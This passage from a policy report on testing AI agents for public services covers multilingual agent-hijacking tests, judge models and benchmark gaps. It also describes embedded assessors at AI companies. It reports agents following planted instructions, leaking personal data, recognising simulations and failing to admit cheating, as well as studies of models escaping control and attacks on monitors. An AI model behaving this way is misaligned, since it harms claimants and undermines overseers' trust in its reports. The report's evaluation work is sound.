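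An agent can also seem safe only because it is incompetent. The smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team concluded that the model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in that language as they become more capable. A tester should record separately whether the agent tried to do something harmful and whether it succeeded.

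Two models judged the transcripts, and people then marked the same transcripts. The larger model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Some judges misunderstood the task. In one example, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it. One judge wrote that an agent had started a task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

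The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. Leniency can raise the pass rate considerably. Suppose people pass 46 of 100 transcripts, and a judge passes 20 that they failed and fails 5 that they passed. The judge's pass rate would be 61%.

Human marks aren't a perfect standard either. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test and writing pass and fail conditions for each task. The French team suggested telling the judge which kind of task it was reading, since the testers already knew. This would prevent some errors, including the mistake about the stolen accounts.

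The simulated tools also caused problems. A search tool modelled on GitHub, a website for sharing code, didn't accept the site's usual search terms, so agents that used them correctly got errors. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One created false personal data but warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have refused in a more realistic test.

The UK led the part on cyber security, in which two open-weight models attempted 119 hacking tasks ten times each. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and the other did so on 49%, so a single run would have been a poor guide to either model. The margin of error shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

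Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference in this exercise. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but more tokens didn't help because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. The 2026 results, which seem to contradict this, came from different models. UK AISI explains that, until recently, many models stopped making progress early, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Token limits that were ample for one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

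Faults in the test also lowered some scores. On the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes similar faults, along with refusals, in a review of 6,390 transcripts. A benefits office could catch many of these faults by asking an employee to process every test letter in the sandbox before testing the agent, using the same tools the agent will use.

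Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller test of 12 realistic office and customer service tasks. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data.

### Few benchmarks fit public services

A council that doesn't want to write its own test might look for a published one. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for benchmarks that would suit a council (*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, 2026). They searched an online archive and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences for papers containing "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", and had about 1,300 after removing duplicates.

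From research on public administration, they derived these criteria for a good benchmark:

- It tests a whole process, in which later tasks depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or have to meet the same requirements.
- The results include cost and fairness as well as the success rate.

The first criterion would have been relevant to the Dutch benefits scandal. According to research cited by Rystrøm and colleagues, such failures stem partly from too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

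No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported a measure of fairness, such as whether an agent performs equally well in different languages, while 20.7% reported cost and 77.6% reported neither. Just eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, and none tested anything close to housing benefit claims.

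A language model classified the papers, and Rystrøm and colleagues checked its labels against their own hand labels for 54 of them. The two sets matched well on cost, fairness and relevance to the public sector, but poorly on whether a benchmark tested a whole process. The model labelled 27% of the papers in the comparison as meeting that last criterion, against 9% for the human labellers, so there may be fewer than eight suitable benchmarks.

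The researchers argue that they were generally stricter than the model, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a complete benchmark. But the model was stricter on relevance to the public sector, accepting 15% of papers where the researchers accepted 24%, and slightly stricter on cost, so it could have missed one. The evidence for a general shortage is still convincing, because so few papers report fairness at all.

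### Singapore's framework and its trial with Google

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, explains how organisations can build tests for their own agents. It reached version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. It covers limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

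IMDA recommends testing before deployment whether the agent completes the task, follows the organisation's procedures and uses tools correctly, and how it copes with errors and unusual cases. Using tools correctly means choosing the right tools and using them in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. Agents that work together need testing separately and as a group, since one compromised agent could affect the others.

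The advice on marking transcripts fits the results of the joint test. A program can check structured actions, such as the amount of a payment, while people or model judges assess the reasoning. Someone also has to review the whole run, because each step can seem reasonable even when the overall pattern is wrong. The chapter on testing gives no minimum number of runs and no pass mark, so two companies could follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

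One of the framework's case studies describes a test that would be easy to copy. The property company City Developments Limited has an agent that answers employees' questions from internal data. A testing firm, Knovel Engineering, logged in through seven accounts with different permissions and, from each one, asked indirect questions about data the account wasn't supposed to see. For example, an employee with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the replies with those an authorised user received. A benefits office could use the same method to find out whether its agent would tell someone about a neighbour's claim.

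In August 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), GovTech and IMDA also began a four-month trial of computer-use agents with Google. These agents look at a screen, click and type as a person would. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses.

**Checking government websites.** The agent correctly identified faults that the testers had planted, including dead pages and leftover filler text.

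**Testing the safety of chatbots.** The agent typed adversarial prompts into chatbots in several languages and formats. CSA concludes that agents can do this reliably on a large scale, though with some errors. IMDA adds that the agent struggled to reproduce longer replies accurately because it worked from screenshots. In a safety test, a small copying error could remove the harmful part of a reply and make the chatbot look safe.

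The agent could guide people through complex applications for social assistance, but in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. In its reasoning logs, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it knew. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have passed these applications.

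The testers also tried agent hijacking by having a chatbot reply with malicious instructions. In some cases, the agent followed them and opened a web address the attacker had chosen. Restricting the agent to an approved list of websites would block this, regardless of the model's output.

Neither agency's account gives error rates, so the trial is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It still supports IMDA's advice to introduce agents gradually. GovTech did this with coding agents, at first giving them only to its own employees for use on lower-risk systems.

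### Tests that fail outright

Each of the tests below still produces a result for an agent, so its failure is easy to overlook. Some remain useful for a smaller purpose, such as using accuracy on single questions to help an office decide which models to try.

| Test | Why it fails for an agent |
|---|---|
| Using accuracy on single questions to predict success on whole tasks | Small error rates add up over many steps, and the score doesn't show which errors the agent would repair. |
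| Marking only the agent's final message | The message may report one payment when the database contains two, or leave out that the agent opened somebody else's file. |
| Comparing the agent's actions with one stored sequence | An agent that takes a different but equally correct route would fail. |
| Running each task once | One success doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again tomorrow. |
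| Asking the agent whether it followed the rules | Models often fail to acknowledge cheating, or describe it as allowed. |
| Treating failure at one token limit as proof that a model lacks an ability | The agent may have run out of tokens before it could finish. |
| Applying SHAP or LIME to a whole task | Removing an early input can change every later step, so the tester ends up explaining a different run. |
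| Adding typing errors to the user's request to test for hijacking | The attack arrives later, in a letter or web page that the agent reads, so this test never includes it. |

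## How could regulators' tooling keep pace?

The easiest ways for regulators to catch up are to share test software and to keep their rules separate from their tests, so that they can replace an outdated test without rewriting the rule. Governments already do some of both. A more ambitious idea is to embed external assessors in AI companies. The assessors get information that no toolkit could provide, but the companies still control much of what the public sees.

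### A shared software base

A regulator that builds on existing software only needs to add the questions, a way to score the answers and a pass mark, because the software already queries models, handles errors and keeps logs. For example, a housing regulator could write 150 questions on eviction law and publish them as an Inspect test, which every landlord could run on its own chatbot.

In its guide for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends shared software such as Inspect or Moonshot because it reduces coding mistakes and makes results easier to repeat. It also advises testers to build each test from interchangeable parts. The housing regulator could then replace its questions when the law changes and keep the same scoring.

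UK AISI reports that other governments have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools. Apollo Research says it would have needed months to build some of Inspect's features. Sharing tools saves programming time, but it may not shorten the lag by much. Singapore still had to write its Starter Kit because Moonshot didn't cover what companies should test or how to judge the answers.

The software is free to use, but somebody has to maintain it. UK AISI spent two years building its testing infrastructure and describes the Engineering Playbook as a snapshot that it will keep updating. Other countries therefore rely on British funding for upkeep. If that funding ended, they could take over the open-source code, provided they had the engineers to maintain it.

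### Stable requirements and replaceable tests

A requirement can last for years if it describes an outcome, such as "the system must not reveal one claimant's data to another", but a test of it may be out of date within months as attackers find new methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has some lasting requirements that don't depend on particular benchmarks. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is sound), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it).

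The network recommends three-part version numbers to keep track of changes to tests. A test might start as 1.0.0. Fixing a bug makes it 1.0.1, adding questions makes it 1.1.0, and a significant redesign makes it 2.0.0.

Even a small change to a test can affect the results. Suppose a chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, or 90%. The regulator adds 50 harder questions, and the chatbot gets 35 of them right. Its score drops to 215 out of 250, or 86%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. If the pass mark is 90%, the company would now fail. The regulator should therefore publish separate scores for the old and new questions, at least for the first year.

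Tests can also become outdated even if their wording stays the same, because the questions have leaked into training data or because all the leading models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. A regulator could give each version of a test an expiry date and require companies to retest sooner if their model changes. The closest existing example is China's rule that providers update their question banks every month.

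The main cost is paying staff to write and check new questions. One legal objection is that officials who can replace a test can make a rule stricter or weaker without consulting anyone. They could limit this risk by consulting on redesigns but not on bug fixes, and by running the old and new versions side by side before the new one counts. Software developers routinely use version numbers, but there is little evidence yet on how well versioned tests work in AI regulation.

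### Pooling work between countries

No single institute has the staff or languages to test everything. The joint agent test covered nine languages because members from different countries could translate the tasks and check the transcripts. The network that ran the test began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced that the network had a new name and that Britain would coordinate it.

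In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they test
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget
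- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give margins of error and make the test realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members also listed five open questions. By their July meeting in Seoul, individual institutes had published papers on three of them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

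| Open question in February | Progress by July |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole systems, not just models? | Singapore's paper covers realistic test environments, data and metrics |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada's paper favours as much openness as possible, except for dangerous details |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France's paper advises starting with the decision that the results will inform |
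| Should every evaluation start from a theory of how harm could occur? | Still open |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Still open |

Each of the three papers gives one institute's views, so the network as a whole hasn't necessarily agreed to them. France suggests starting with light testing and going deeper only if the first results show a reason to. This is probably the most useful advice for a small regulator.

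The network also finished its first guide in time for Seoul. Some of its advice suits large benchmarks better than small ones. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model. The network advises them to do this on 70–80% of the questions and keep the rest for the final score, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions that count. But an office with 200 questions would have only 40–60 left. If a model scores 90% on 50 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points, twice as wide as with all 200. The network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

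The members finished the guide seven months after the San Diego meeting, which is fast for an international committee. They managed it partly by leaving out agents, red teaming and advice on writing new tests, which regulators need most. They plan to work on agents next.

### Faster standards in the United States

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity.

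CAISI had already asked companies in January how they secure agents and test that security. The request covered only agents that make lasting changes outside their own system, MeriTalk reports. That would include an agent that pays housing benefit but not a chatbot that answers questions about it.

By 27 March, NIST had received about 400 responses and held a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools. It was also collecting comments on a paper about how agents prove their identity and get permission to act, but it had not yet published its guidelines on agent security. These are reasonable first steps, but none gives regulators a test they can run.

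NIST is also trying to speed up standards in general through "zero drafts". Standards committees often start without a draft, so NIST writes the first full text, collects public comments and hands the result to a standards body. As of March, it had published outlines for two of these, one on testing AI and one on documenting datasets and models.

A good first draft of a standard could save a committee months of writing, but it won't save much time if the members disagree about the substance, which takes longer to settle than the wording. Letting industry lead has a trade-off, because companies know how their agents fail but also have reasons to prefer standards that their products already meet. A regulator could use a draft standard before the committee finishes, as long as it labels the results with the draft's version.

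### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. For example, a test at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during OpenAI's own testing. Outsiders also can't learn from the model itself whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of it.

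In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside assessors "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

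OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
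| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to escape human control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
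| Other limits | METR can criticise a redaction but not reveal what it hid | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of Altman's promise.

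Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests it refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who she says "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

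Access has already produced some useful findings. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is harder to assess. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and a large amount of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

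Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories announced in October allow. The work began in August, under earlier terms, which may explain the difference. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

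This kind of assessment takes a lot of skilled labour. METR's study used about 27 weeks of work on one question at one company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

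### Using AI to write and run tests

Language models can write test material much faster than people. According to NIST, CAISI tested agent hijacking by building a copy of Google's office software and having language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. Writing that many emails and documents by hand would have taken a large team.

CAISI also built a system that writes attacks using evolutionary search. It tries many attacks, keeps the ones that get furthest, changes them slightly and tries again. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, the system looks for new weaknesses in each new model. CAISI measures how much searching it takes to break each one. NIST reports that the system finds strong attacks even against leading models.

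The evidence is weaker for questions with no clear sign of success. It is easy to see whether an attack got the agent to send a file, but judging an answer about housing benefit takes someone who knows what the right answer is. A model that drafts questions from the official guidance will also tend to produce ones the guidance already answers, and may never produce one like "My ex is still on the tenancy, do I have to tell you?" Caseworkers hear such questions every week, so they should add their own.

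Using AI to mark answers has a similar problem. In the joint agent test, for example, model judges often disagreed with people. The network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. It suggests several remedies, including prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human marks to correct a large number of machine marks:

corrected pass rate = J + (h − j)

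J is the judge's pass rate on answers that no person has marked. On a separate random sample that both people and the judge have marked, h is the people's pass rate and j is the judge's.

Suppose a judge marks 2,000 answers, and both people and the judge mark another 200. People pass 168 of the 200, or 84%. The table shows what two judges would add, assuming each has the same pass rate on both sets.

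| Method | Disagreements with people | Judge's pass rate | Corrected pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | – | 84% | 5.1 points |
| People and a weak judge | 24 of 200 | 92% | 84% | 4.8 points |
| People and a better judge | 8 of 200 | 86% | 84% | 3.1 points |

The weak judge's own score is 8 points too high. The correction removes that error, but the 2,000 extra marks hardly improve precision. An agency should therefore measure how often its judge agrees with people before paying for thousands of automated marks. It also has to repeat the human marking when the judge or the tested model changes, since the judge may make different mistakes on a new model's answers.

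### When a supplier updates the model

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to process letters about rent increases, and the supplier plans to replace the underlying model in 30 days. The agency has 200 test letters in a sandbox, with pass marks it set before first launching the agent. It runs the old and new models side by side on these letters.

| What the agency checks | What reruns automatically | What needs people |
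|---|---|---|
| Payments | A program runs each letter five times and reads the payment log | Caseworkers study every letter whose result changed |
| Privacy | A program lists the files that the agent opened | Staff update the test if access rules have changed |
| Hijacking | A program replays known attacks and searches for new ones | Red teamers try attacks designed for the new model |
| Fairness | A program swaps claimants' names and compares the payments | An analyst investigates any differences |
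| Replies to claimants | A model judge marks all of them | Caseworkers mark a random sample |

The old model gets 180 letters right in all five runs, and the new one gets 184. The new model gets ten letters right that the old one got wrong, but fails six that the old one got right. The average improvement is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the difference could be due to chance. An automatic rule requiring the new model to be "no worse on average" might well approve it.

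A caseworker then reads the six new failures and notices that all involve joint tenancies. When the rent rises by £45 for two tenants who claim separately, the new model pays one of them the full £45 instead of £22.50. The error is consistent and would affect every such household.

The official who runs the service should decide whether to approve the new model, because she is responsible for wrong payments. She could approve it for single tenancies and send joint ones to staff until the agency has fixed the problem. The agency's head of security should be able to block the update if the hijacking tests fail. The supplier can explain what changed but shouldn't help decide. A regulator couldn't approve every update at every agency, so it would do better to require a record of each decision and inspect some of them.

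Suppliers don't always announce changes. The network warns that a provider can change how it runs a model, for instance by using less precise numbers to save computing power, and that this can weaken the model without changing its name. To detect such changes, the agency could test the agent every night on ten letters chosen at random from the 180 that the old model always got right. If a hidden change made the agent fail 20% of such letters, the first night's test would have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. Any failure would trigger the full test.

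The agency also needs a plan in case the new model fails and the supplier withdraws the old one anyway. Staff would have to process the letters by hand. A contract that guarantees notice and a period of overlap would help, but a small agency may not have the bargaining power to get one.

### Depending on the companies being tested

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the Anthropic study and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

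Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank can't end an examiner's access over a report it dislikes, whereas METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

There are some good replies to Gyges. METR took no payment for the study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR was also free to disclose that redactions had hidden important evidence, and it did. Transluce can complain to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete findings. These safeguards make it harder for a company to hide a problem quietly, but they don't let anyone outside the company check the evidence.

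The British Parliament has already run into this limit. In November 2026 the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused, saying the information could help competitors. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

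Regulators depend on companies in less obvious ways too. Anthropic supplies the model behind GOV.UK Chat and also took part in its red teaming. A regulator that uses one company's model to judge another's product relies on both companies. Regulators can reduce this dependence by keeping their own secret test questions, paying for their own access and checking important results with a judge model from a different developer. To inspect a company's training process, they would still need the company's consent or a law that requires access.
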